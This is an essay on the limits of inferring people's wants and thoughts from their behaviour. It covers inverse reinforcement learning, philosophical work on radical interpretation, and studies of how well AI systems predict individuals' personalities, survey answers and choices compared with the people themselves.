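Asking the anti-rational woman what she likes doesn't help, because answering is also an action. She gives whichever answer she least wants to give, so she says that she loves coffee. Alpay and Alpay make a related point about personal archives. Even an endless record of someone's actions may not reveal which action they would prefer.

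Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less absurd example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and two opposite motives could explain her move. She may want to win the money and be judging by the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he has the tens.

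In practice, an observer could learn more by watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. Someone who could look inside her head might also see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob's behaviour. But they would first have to know what each process in her brain represents, and inferring that from behaviour requires some of the same assumptions.

The ambiguity matters most to someone who wants to help. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if a helper assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which the result falls short of the best possible by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

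### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd ones, such as that the woman hates coffee and always does what she hates. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and the absurd explanations are among the simplest by that measure.

Any planner and reward function that fit the woman's behaviour are enough to generate her policy, because a program can apply the planner to the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy. The indifferent explanation has "follow this policy" as its planner and a reward function that is zero everywhere, so it is hardly any longer than the policy. Turning a sensible explanation into its anti-rational opposite takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward function. Armstrong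 and Mindermann found that taking the program's running time into account doesn't solve the problem either.

The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to separate what someone wants from all their biases. In experiments, people's bids for goods depended partly on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would need to specify how much of each bid reflects a real desire for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the true explanation more complicated than the absurd ones, but they call this a conjecture and haven't proved it.

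The conjecture matters because even small differences in length can greatly change how probable an explanation is. A strict rule of simplicity halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit in its description, so a difference of 10 bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. If the true explanation turned out to be the shortest, such a rule could make it much more probable than the indifferent one. But the lengths also depend on the programming language, so two extra minus signs in a rival explanation are a poor reason to conclude that someone likes coffee.

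### What an observer can recover with assumptions

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much an observer can learn about a person's reward function by making assumptions about how people choose. They call a reward function "partially identifiable" if several reward functions fit the same behaviour.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, much as it makes no difference whether prices are in dollars or cents. An observer can remove other ambiguities by watching someone in different environments. Amin and Singh proved that a few environments are enough if the observer can design them freely and the person always chooses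 optimally. Even then, the observer can't rule out that the person cares about nothing, in which case any behaviour would be optimal. Without the assumption of optimal choice, new environments don't help, because the anti-rational woman behaves like the rational one in all of them.

Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from choices. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) calculate that even a small model, with ten situations and two possible actions in each, has 211 unknown numbers describing the person's preferences, beliefs and patience. Complete knowledge of the person's behaviour provides only ten numbers from which to infer them.

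An observer may be unable to tell whether someone enjoys an activity or only what it leads to. Suppose a man walks to a café for coffee every morning. He may dislike the walk (−1) and love the coffee (+3), or he may mildly enjoy both (+1 each). The total is 2 either way, so either explanation fits his behaviour. But once he has a machine that makes equally good coffee at home, he will stop going if he dislikes the walk and keep going if he enjoys it.

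It is much easier to infer what someone believes if the observer already knows what they want. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that reasonably assumed a server wants to win the game. With some further assumptions, the researchers could infer from the players' serves how they thought serve direction affected their chances. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that, under a specified model of choice, an observer can in principle infer both preferences and beliefs from decisions, even when the beliefs are mistaken.

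Other ambiguities remain even when the model is specified. According to *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), a standard model of choice can't separate the size of a reward from the noise in someone's decisions, because only the ratio of the two affects behaviour. Someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can therefore look the same as someone who cares little but chooses carefully. Inverse planning has the same ambiguity, because its formula depends only on the product of β and an action's value.

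An observer can also accept a range of answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) starts from several people who perform a task imperfectly and assumes a limit on how far each falls short of the best performance. It then keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. The observer doesn't have to assume exactly how people make mistakes, but still has to choose the limits.

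### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

An observer's model of how people choose will never be exactly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that misjudging the amount of noise in someone's choices does no serious harm, because the inferred reward function still ranks every possible plan correctly. But even a tiny mistake about how much the person values the future, or about what their actions lead to, can make the inferred reward function very inaccurate. On a scale from 0 (the same ranking of plans as the true reward function) to 1 (the opposite ranking), none of the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5 when either mistake is present.

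For example, suppose someone loses 99 units of reward today by taking an action and gains 100 tomorrow. If a reward tomorrow is worth 99% as much to them as the same reward today, the loss and gain cancel out. If it is worth 98% as much, they lose 1 unit overall. When both amounts are a thousand times larger, they lose 1,000 units overall, which could outweigh everything else they care about. An observer who assumes 99% would see no difference between a reward function that includes this action's loss and gain and one that omits both.

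These are worst cases, and few people may have wants like these. Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer could avoid some of the problem by ruling out certain reward functions in advance, but this would backfire if one of them were the true one. Their other paper cites an experimental study by Chan and colleagues, who found that inaccurate models of choice can cause large errors in the inferred reward function. More accurate models reduced the errors, which suggests that better psychology would help in practice even though it can't provide a guarantee.

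### Pain that never shows

Hilary Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* argues against logical behaviourism, the view held by some philosophers in the mid-twentieth century that being in pain simply means being disposed to behave in certain ways. Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain as much as anyone else but have learned to suppress every involuntary sign of it. In the retelling on Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *The Failure of Logical Behaviorism (Putnam)*, they don't even jerk a hand back from a hot stove. Putnam then imagines people who never talk about pain either. If such people are possible, pain can't be the same thing as pain behaviour.

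The behaviour of these people gives no information about whether they are in pain. If they are in pain half the time, an observer who sees only their behaviour can expect to guess correctly no more than half the time. Context might still help, because an observer who sees a hand on a hot stove will naturally infer pain. But the observer must have learned that burns hurt from their own experience or from people outside the community, since nobody in it has ever shown or reported pain from a burn.

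Putnam also imagined that scientists could detect the pain from waves the brain gives off. These waves would be much better evidence than silence, but relying on them would require a similar assumption. The scientists would presumably have to learn which waves accompany pain by studying people who report it, then assume that the same waves accompany pain in people who don't.

Putnam's example shows only that a mental state could be completely hidden. Real people usually reveal something about their mental states, but these often remain partly hidden, as with the ThoughtTrace users whose messages fitted several different reactions to a chatbot's reply.

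### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

In 1960, decades before Armstrong and Mindermann, the philosopher of language Willard Van Orman Quine described a similar problem. He imagined a linguist trying to translate a completely unfamiliar language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", because one is never present without the other. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and either meaning of "gavagai" could fit the answer, given a suitable translation of that phrase.

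Quine concluded that two incompatible translations of a language could both fit everything its speakers would ever say, and that there would then be no fact about which was right. His claim goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's, since they assume that people have particular wants, even if behaviour alone can't reveal them.

Donald Davidson stressed that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and the meanings of their words at the same time. If someone utters what seems to be the sentence for "it's raining" under a clear sky, they may be wrong about the weather, or the interpreter may be wrong about the sentence. Davidson's answer was the principle of charity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into coherence and correspondence. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together (coherence) and are mostly true (correspondence).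 Davidson thought some indeterminacy would remain but that it was harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. According to the encyclopedia's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the general conclusion is that no way of determining what someone means and believes is uniquely correct.

An observer can reasonably start with charity, the assumption that a stranger is sensible, but this doesn't prove that the resulting interpretation is right. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn objects that if interpretation had to be charitable, traditional doubts about whether other people have minds would not arise, which McGinn considers absurd.

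David Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man named Karl, including what happens inside his body, could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed several principles that a good interpretation should satisfy together. For example, Karl should believe and want roughly what we would in his place, and his beliefs and desires should make his actions rational. An interpretation on which Karl always does what he least wants fails both principles badly. Lewis suspected that if two very different interpretations ever satisfied all the principles perfectly, this would only show that we had missed a principle.

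Lewis added in a postscript to *Radical Interpretation* that an interpretation should work for Karl's whole kind, and for Karl at other times and in other circumstances, as well as for Karl now. This would help with Alice's poker game. If people whose brains are in the same state as hers are usually trying to win money, she probably is too.

### Assuming that people are alike

The main reply to underdetermination follows naturally from Lewis. People can assume that others are built much as they are, so they don't have to interpret each other from scratch. I know from my own case that I usually drink coffee because I like it. The woman in the kitchen has a brain and body like mine, so it would be strange if she had the opposite desires and chose in the opposite way.

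Evolution gives us no reason to rule out anti-rational people, because the anti-rational woman eats, drinks and avoids danger exactly as the rational one does and so is just as likely to survive. Our reasons for doubting that she is anti-rational are her similarity to people whose minds we think we understand and our reluctance to believe in such a perfect coincidence of opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. Since behaviour alone can't justify the judgements, they conclude that people must share assumptions of this kind that they didn't learn from observation. These assumptions may well be correct, but watching someone can't confirm them. If an observer starts out thinking that one person in a million is anti-rational, a lifetime of watching the woman drink coffee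 will leave the probability that she is anti-rational at one in a million, because both explanations predict every cup.

The assumption works better the more similar people are in the relevant way. It works well for thirst and the pain of a burn, although a few people are born unable to feel pain. It works less well for facial expressions, which are stronger in some countries than others.

Inference that relies on shared ideas of rationality is especially weak when people disagree about what counts as a reasonable choice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research that found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour. In another study they cite, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risky choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. An observer may therefore rely on ideas of rationality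 that the person being observed doesn't share.

Similarity also can't supply missing details. An observer can use it to infer that the woman at the front door is probably thinking about something she has left behind, but not whether she is picturing the kitchen counter.

An AI system can't assume that people are built the way it is, but it can learn from people's writing what they assume about each other. This could make its interpretations as sensible as ours, but could also lead it to repeat our mistakes.

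### Predicting behaviour without knowing the reason

These limits do not prevent an observer from predicting behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from physics alone. They could foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he placed an order for shares, without ever thinking of him as wanting the shares. Dennett thought the Martians would still miss something real, even though all their predictions would be correct. The broker could have placed the same order through countless different movements, and only someone who knows what he wants can easily see what those movements have in common.

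Armstrong and Mindermann's observer is in much the same position. By assumption, the observer knows what the woman will do in every situation, but can't tell whether she likes coffee. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations all predict that she will have coffee again tomorrow. An observer who only wants to predict her behaviour can use whichever is easiest.

Real observers have much less information, but they can still make useful predictions. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred the preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers from the routes they took, then correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in held-out data. The predictions didn't depend on finding the true reward function. A driver might avoid a road because it is steep or because it feels unsafe, and the prediction would be the same as long as the road stayed both steep and unsafe.

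Predictions become riskier when circumstances change, because explanations that led to the same predictions before may now lead to different ones. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that some predictions about new circumstances hold under every explanation that fits the evidence, while others depend on which explanation is true. If a café raises its price slightly, a man who walks there each morning will probably keep going whether he loves the coffee or enjoys the walk. But a company that wants to sell him a coffee machine needs to know which it is, because he is less likely to buy one if he goes for the walk.

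## The argument that a capable observer could model people better than they model themselves

A company selling coffee machines would benefit from knowing whether a man goes to the café for the coffee or the walk, which he may never have asked himself. Some people who write about AI expect that a sufficiently capable system will one day know most of us better than we know ourselves.

Whether this is plausible depends on which predictions the system's are compared with. Suppose it tries to predict whether a woman will accept a job in another city. It might predict her decision better than her sister and colleagues can, or better than she can herself a month beforehand. It might also predict her better than she can predict it, for instance when she guesses which job it will recommend. Each of these could be true without the others. If she couldn't predict the system at all, it would do better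 in the third comparison even if its predictions about her were mediocre.

The usual argument is that behaviour carries information about the mind, that people extract only part of it, and that a system with more data and computation will extract more. For the system to model a person better than they model themselves, and not just better than their friends do, the person's self-knowledge must also be poor enough to surpass. Some things will stay hidden from any observer, so the argument also depends on the assumption that they don't matter for whatever the system is used to do.

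Few people would dispute that behaviour carries some information about mental states, but no amount of computation can extract more information than the behaviour contains. The argument's other premises need evidence.

### What people miss in each other

Some of the best-known evidence that people miss a lot comes from Facebook. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) estimated the personality scores of 86,220 volunteers from the pages they had "liked". Friends of some of the volunteers filled in a short questionnaire about them. The computer's estimates correlated with the volunteers' own ratings at 0.56 on average, and the friends' ratings did so at 0.49. The computer needed about 10 likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or housemate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse.

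The 2015 contest was about lasting traits, and the computer, unlike the friends, had learned from thousands of other people which likes go with which scores. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave Facebook posts from the same research project to language models without such training and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each user would. With the posts, the models' answers were not consistently more accurate than general population tendencies or the models' default answers. The study used old models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, but the result suggests that much of the computer's success in 2015 came from training on other people's known scores.

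People also make poor use of the evidence they have. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, cites research from as early as the 1950s in which simple formulas beat experts at clinical judgements based on a few cues. The formulas had no more information than the experts and needed hardly any computation.

### Recognising an author from a short text

More recent evidence comes from writing style. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023, since updated) lists several 2026 reports of AI systems recognising who wrote a text. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported that an AI identified her from only 150 words. Other reports describe Claude Opus 4.7 recognising the bloggers Olli Järviniemi and Linch.

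Picking out one writer from a million equally likely candidates takes about 20 bits of information, so Piper's 150 words would need to provide an average of only about 0.13 bits each about who wrote them. Most human readers would still fail to identify the writer. The reports support the premise that people leave information unused. They don't show how often AI systems succeed, because they come from people who have published a great deal under names readers know, and someone whose AI system guessed wrong has less reason to write about it.

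Recognising an author is also much easier in principle than inferring a mental state. An author's identity stays the same across texts, and a model's training data may include hundreds of that author's articles, each with the correct name attached. Nobody has labelled people's passing thoughts on that scale. A model could identify Piper as the author of a paragraph about tax policy without inferring whether she was bored when she wrote it.

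Identification can still help indirectly by supplying context. Once a system identifies who wrote an anonymous paragraph, it can draw on everything that person has published. This could reveal a lot about the writer's settled beliefs, a fair amount about their likely goals, and very little about their mood when they wrote it.

### How an imitator can surpass the people it imitates

In a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that learning mainly by predicting text people wrote does not limit language models to human ability. In one of his examples, someone can easily multiply the primes 83 and 97 and then write "8,051 = 83 × 97". But a system that predicts the text from left to right gets 8,051 first and has to find its factors, which is harder than multiplying them.

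Predicting a person can likewise take more intelligence than being that person. A chess beginner blunders without effort, but to predict the blunder, an observer has to know which threats that beginner will overlook. Yudkowsky's argument removes a supposed limit on what a predictor could learn, but it doesn't show how much any real system will learn. A system can also reduce its errors a good deal just by learning what most people do.

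Cunningham describes several ways in which an imitator could do better than the people it learns from. In his mathematical model, each question has several features, coded as 1 or −1, and the true answer is a weighted sum of them:

answer = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃

People know what they have observed, and the computer learns only from what they write down. Suppose the task is to predict a woman's mood on a scale from 0 to 10. Her partner has noticed that on quiet days her mood is 8 when she has slept well and 5 when she hasn't. A colleague has noticed that when she has slept well, it is 8 on quiet days and 6 on busy ones. Neither has seen her on a busy day after a bad night. A computer that reads both accounts can work out that bad sleep lowers her mood by 3 points and a busy day lowers it by 2, then subtract both from 8 to predict a mood of 3.

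This works only if the two effects are additive, which they may not be. Bad sleep might matter much more on a busy day. But the example shows how a system could combine two sources to answer a question about someone that can't be answered from either source alone, without observing anything new.

Cunningham's other mechanisms could also plausibly help a system predict people. Averaging many people's guesses cancels some of their errors. A system can answer as a bereavement counsellor would when the question is about grief, and as a bookmaker would when it is about gambling. It may also detect patterns that people overlook, such as a mood that follows a monthly cycle. And it can learn what people know but can't explain, such as how a mother can tell that her son is upset.

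In the same model, a computer imitating people will generally do worse than they do on what they know but haven't written down. It also does worse when people write about things they don't understand. Both problems are common when the subject is an ordinary individual. The woman's sister has probably never written down most of what she knows about her, while people who hardly know her may have posted plenty of opinions.

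### Predicting choices in experiments

Centaur, the language model trained on millions of choices from psychology experiments, is the clearest evidence that more data can improve predictions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. The reported scores imply that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a participant actually made. The figure was about 57% for psychologists' specialised models and 56% for the language model Centaur was built from.

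Centaur also did well on some tasks that weren't in its training data. It kept its lead when an experiment about spaceships became one about magic carpets, and when a game with two options gained a third. It predicted people's choices in economic games with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial player with only 35%, which suggests it had learned something specific to people.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, which could include people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. They tested it on the four tasks where it had done best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J", Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except the list of choices, it still did better on two.

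However, Centaur predicted best when it had the full text. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the tests don't refute the wider research programme. A tendency to repeat answers is also evidence about what someone will do next, at least while the situation stays the same. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues ran their own tests and found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's.

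A more basic limitation for this argument is that Binz and colleagues mainly compared Centaur with other models. They did not compare it with predictions made by the participants' friends or by the participants themselves. The specialised models it beat used the same parameter values for everyone, and Centaur's only information about each participant came from their earlier choices in the same session. The data included almost nothing about participants' personality or history.

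### Simulating particular people

Studies that simulate particular people are a more direct test. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. Each spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions, then answered surveys and played economic games for real money. For each participant, a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) received some of this material and tried to answer other questions as that person would. The table shows how often the predictions matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances.

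| Basis of the prediction | Matching answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3 |
| Age, sex, politics and other demographic facts | 60.4 |
| The interview | 69.4 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| The same, using a smaller model trained on other participants' answers to these questions | 75.2 |
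| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5 |

The first version of the study became known for finding that simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. The best simulation by Claude Opus 5.5 now reaches 92% on that measure. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%, though, so 92% is less impressive than it sounds. Measured from that baseline, the simulation covers about two-thirds of the distance to people's own consistency, which is still a good result.

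The interviews helped because they often covered the same subjects as the survey questions. Park and colleagues estimate that in a typical interview, the participant states the answer to about one survey question in ten and gives some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, a participant who says that she is a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Talking longer about the same subjects added little accuracy. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

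The simulations did much worse at predicting what people would do with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulation missed people's choices in the economic games by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Two hours of conversation and a long survey therefore did not help the model predict how generous or trusting someone would be in these games.

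Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found the same weakness over a much wider range of questions. They used "digital twins", language models each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with both the twins and the 1,784 people they represented, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring algorithms. Accuracy, measured by how close a model's answers were to the person's on each scale, was 74.8% for the twins, 74.6% for models given only demographic facts and 73.4% for models given no information about the person.

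The twins did better at ranking people, for example by who would be more willing to share an article. But the average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they modelled was only 0.20. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. The twins also differed too little from each other. They knew too much and reasoned too well, and a model that knows the right answer can easily fail to predict that a particular person won't know it.

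### Why more information about someone often doesn't help

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examines how much of this failure comes from randomness in people's answers. It splits each answer into the average for that question and the person's deviation from it. If people rate jazz at 60 out of 100 on average and one man rates it at 90, his deviation is 30. Because most people are fairly close to the average, a model can score well by predicting 60 for everyone without having learned anything about him.

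In four datasets, the models' predictions accounted for only 2% to 11% of the variation in these deviations. Predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than the models in all four. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, so Ahn and colleagues could separate lasting differences from changes between the two occasions. About 61% of the variation was lasting, and most of that was specific to the question, such as a liking for jazz, rather than a general habit of giving high or low ratings. The model recovered about 10% of this question-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

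Randomness is therefore not the main problem, and the record of a person's earlier answers contains enough information to do better. On that collection, the model accounted for 5.3% of the variation, while a simple statistical formula using the same records accounted for 15.4%. Like the Facebook computer, the formula had the advantage that it could learn from other people's answers to the same questions. Training language models on human answers didn't have the same benefit. The models' answers became more varied as a group, but both of the trained models that Ahn and colleagues examined became worse at predicting the question-specific differences between people.

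In other cases, the information is missing. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had an AI interview 46 adults for an hour each, then asked them to choose what they would do in 25 moral and social dilemmas. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of the answers correctly from the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Predicting the majority answer for everyone would have scored 40.7%. For 85% of the wrong predictions on multiple-choice questions, a second AI model found nothing in the interview that would have pointed to the person's choice. The interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types. The sample was small, but the interviews are unlikely to have improved accuracy on the dilemmas by more than about three percentage points.

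These studies suggest that more data hardly helps unless it bears on the question. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers about subjects such as religion, work and politics, which people had discussed for two hours. The dilemmas and economic games required trade-offs that hardly anyone describes unprompted. The woman who may move for a new job could talk for an hour about ambition and family without making clear which would decide her choice. A record of her last three such decisions would probably be more useful, though few people face them often enough to leave one.

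None of these studies asked friends or relatives to make the same predictions. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) comes closest to comparing a simulation with what acquaintances know. Judges chose between replies a person had written and replies from AI systems using that person's data. Five strangers chose the best AI replies about as often as the real ones, or more often, while seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. With so few judges this is only a hint, but the acquaintances evidently knew something about the person that the simulations had missed.

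AI systems may outperform people more easily at predicting groups than at predicting individuals. According to *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026), Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted the results of social experiments more accurately on average than 2,659 human forecasters, although it consistently overestimated effect sizes.

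### How well people know themselves

The idea that an observer could know us better than we know ourselves owes much to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason for their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

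Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe why they do things. Instead, they give a reason that seems plausible, much as they would when explaining someone else's behaviour. In several studies, people who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

An outsider can therefore know more about the causes of a person's behaviour than that person does. The experimenters could identify the effect of position because they had seen many shoppers choose, while each shopper had seen only their own choice. A system with records of millions of people would have the same advantage. But the shoppers did know which pair they preferred. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about their own attention, sensations, feelings and plans, and usually more than an observer does.

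It is hard to say what it would mean for a system to know someone's current feelings better than they do. Cunningham notes that when human judgement defines the right answer, a computer can't do better than that judgement. If the standard is the person's own report, a system that disagrees with it is wrong by definition. To show that the system knew better, researchers would need another standard, such as what the person does next or says after thinking about it for a week.

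Youyou and colleagues also used other standards, and found that the computer's personality estimates predicted some outcomes in people's lives better than the people's own personality ratings did. But people weren't trying to predict those outcomes when they rated their personalities. Someone's answers to a questionnaire about extraversion may be a poor guide to whether they smoke, but they could tell you if you asked.

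For future behaviour, there is a simple way in which a system could beat the person. Suppose that someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, depending on their mood or how they read the question. Two answers on separate occasions will then agree about 79% of the time:

0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79

A system that knew the person's usual answer would predict their next answer correctly 88% of the time, which is more often than their last answer did. It could do this without any deep insight, just by ignoring the person's passing moods. The 79.5% that Park and colleagues measured is therefore not an upper limit, although their best system scored more than four points below it.

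People's intentions are also an imperfect guide to what they will do. Nearly half of those who intend to exercise don't, so a system that knew how often a man had carried out such plans before could easily predict better than he does whether he will exercise this week. He could use his own record to make the same prediction, but many people prefer to believe that this week will be different.

A therapist can help people understand their own thinking by listening and describing what they hear. The essay *Know thyself* makes the more ambitious suggestion that an AI system could in principle learn to do this from far more cases than any therapist sees, and might eventually show people their thoughts and emotions as they arise. The essay presents this as speculation and expects the best version to come only after superintelligence. An AI system's description might seem accurate to someone because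 it is flattering or vague, so their recognizing themselves in it would be weak evidence that it was true.

### When hidden reasons matter

The last premise, that what stays hidden doesn't matter, is reasonable for many predictions in familiar circumstances. An employer who only wants to know who will resign this year may not care why. But as with the man who walks to the café, the reason matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome. If one employee is leaving because of low pay and another because of a bullying manager, a pay rise will keep only the first.

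### Chance and chaos

One objection is that human behaviour is partly random, or depends on details too small for anyone to measure. Whether the woman takes the new job could depend on a conversation with a stranger on a delayed train.

If small errors keep growing at a steady rate, better measurement helps surprisingly little. Suppose that an observer's error doubles at regular intervals. The prediction stays useful for:

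time = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error)

If prediction errors keep doubling, making the initial measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten doubling times. For example, if errors in predicting a person's location doubled every hour, the forecast would extend by about ten hours. Even an enormously capable system could therefore fail to predict much of what happens to someone next month.

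But many things people do don't depend on such details. The woman will probably have coffee tomorrow whichever train she catches, because habits and goals bring people back to the same behaviour after small disturbances. Chance also limits her own predictions. If a conversation that hasn't happened yet will decide whether she moves, she can't predict her decision either. The system only has to predict people better than they predict themselves, and randomness limits how much better it can do without determining which is more accurate.

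The changes Ahn and colleagues found between people's first and second answers may not all be due to chance. These changes made up 39% of the variation in deviations from the average, and a record of someone's lasting characteristics could not have predicted them. But an observer who knew that a participant had slept badly or just argued with a neighbour might have predicted some of them.

### How much a few video frames can reveal

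People also disagree about how much a very intelligent observer could learn from a tiny amount of data. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a world of brilliant scientists who have years to study each frame of a message from slow-moving aliens. He claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

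The blogger titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that a few webcam frames don't contain enough information. Countless laws of motion fit a few positions of an apple, and many are much simpler than general relativity. The difference between Einstein's and Newton's predictions for the apple is also far too small to see in a webcam image.

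The two claims are partly compatible, because Yudkowsky said only that the reasoner would be considering the theory, not that it would have good reason to believe it. But titotal has the better argument on whether the frames could establish the theory, because an observer can think of more hypotheses by thinking harder but needs evidence or background knowledge to choose among them. Similarly, a brilliant observer who saw a few frames of someone's face could list many thoughts that fit a slight frown and still have no way to tell which one is right.

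However, titotal's argument concerns an observer that starts with almost no knowledge of the world, whereas an AI system that has learned from a large part of what people have written starts with a great deal. Three frames of a woman patting her pockets at her front door would mean little to an alien, but anyone who knows about keys can guess that she is looking for hers. Gwern's directory also lists a 2025 report that OpenAI's o3 model beat a master-level player of GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a photograph was taken. A model can learn in advance how the plants, signs and soil in a photograph of a road differ from place to place, but a face may show no difference between one passing thought and another.

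### People who defy predictions

A person who learns of a prediction can set out to prove it wrong. Suppose a system has to tell a woman whether she will choose coffee or tea, and she has resolved to choose whichever drink it doesn't predict. However intelligent the system is, any prediction it tells her will be wrong.

The system can still predict what she will do. It could put a prediction of "tea" in a sealed envelope, tell her it predicts "coffee", and be right when she chooses tea. Her defiance prevents the system from announcing a correct prediction, but it doesn't make her unpredictable, since someone known for always doing the opposite is quite easy to predict.

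A system that announces probabilities can be correct even when its announcement changes what she does. Suppose that when she hears that the chance of her having coffee is *p*, her actual chance of having it becomes 0.9 − 0.4*p*. If the system announces 90%, the true chance falls to 54%. But if it announces 64%, the true chance is also 64%, so the announcement is correct. As long as her reaction changes smoothly with the number, at least one announcement will be correct, though it may not be very informative. For someone whose chance of having coffee is always 1 − *p*, the only correct announcement is 50%.

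She could also choose by tossing a coin. No system could then predict her choice of drink more than half the time, unless it could predict the toss. This would work for a few choices that she cares about hiding, but hardly anyone would want to choose their job or their friends that way. Most people also never learn what a system has predicted about them, so they can't deliberately defy the prediction.

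### How strong each claim is

AI systems already predict people better than other people do on some tasks. They have beaten friends at judging personality from Facebook likes, matched or beaten students at judging emotion from transcripts, and beaten human forecasters at predicting the results of experiments. These tasks mostly involved traits, averages or broad feelings, and only the Facebook study compared AI with people who knew the person well. No one has tested whether a system could predict the woman's decision about the job better than her sister could. A system with only an hour's interview probably couldn't, but one with years of her messages and records of her past decisions seems likely to do so eventually, because it could use far more of that material than her sister remembers.

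A system could plausibly model people better than they model themselves when it comes to the causes of their behaviour and the habits they deceive themselves about. This is much less plausible for their current thoughts and feelings, because they have information that their behaviour may not reveal. For new choices, the evidence so far favours the person. People's own earlier answers still predict their later ones better than the best simulations do, both in surveys and in economic games. But an earlier answer to the same question is an unusually good clue, and there is none for a decision someone has never faced. A fair test would compare people's forecasts of their own behaviour in new situations with a system's forecasts, which none of the simulation studies did.

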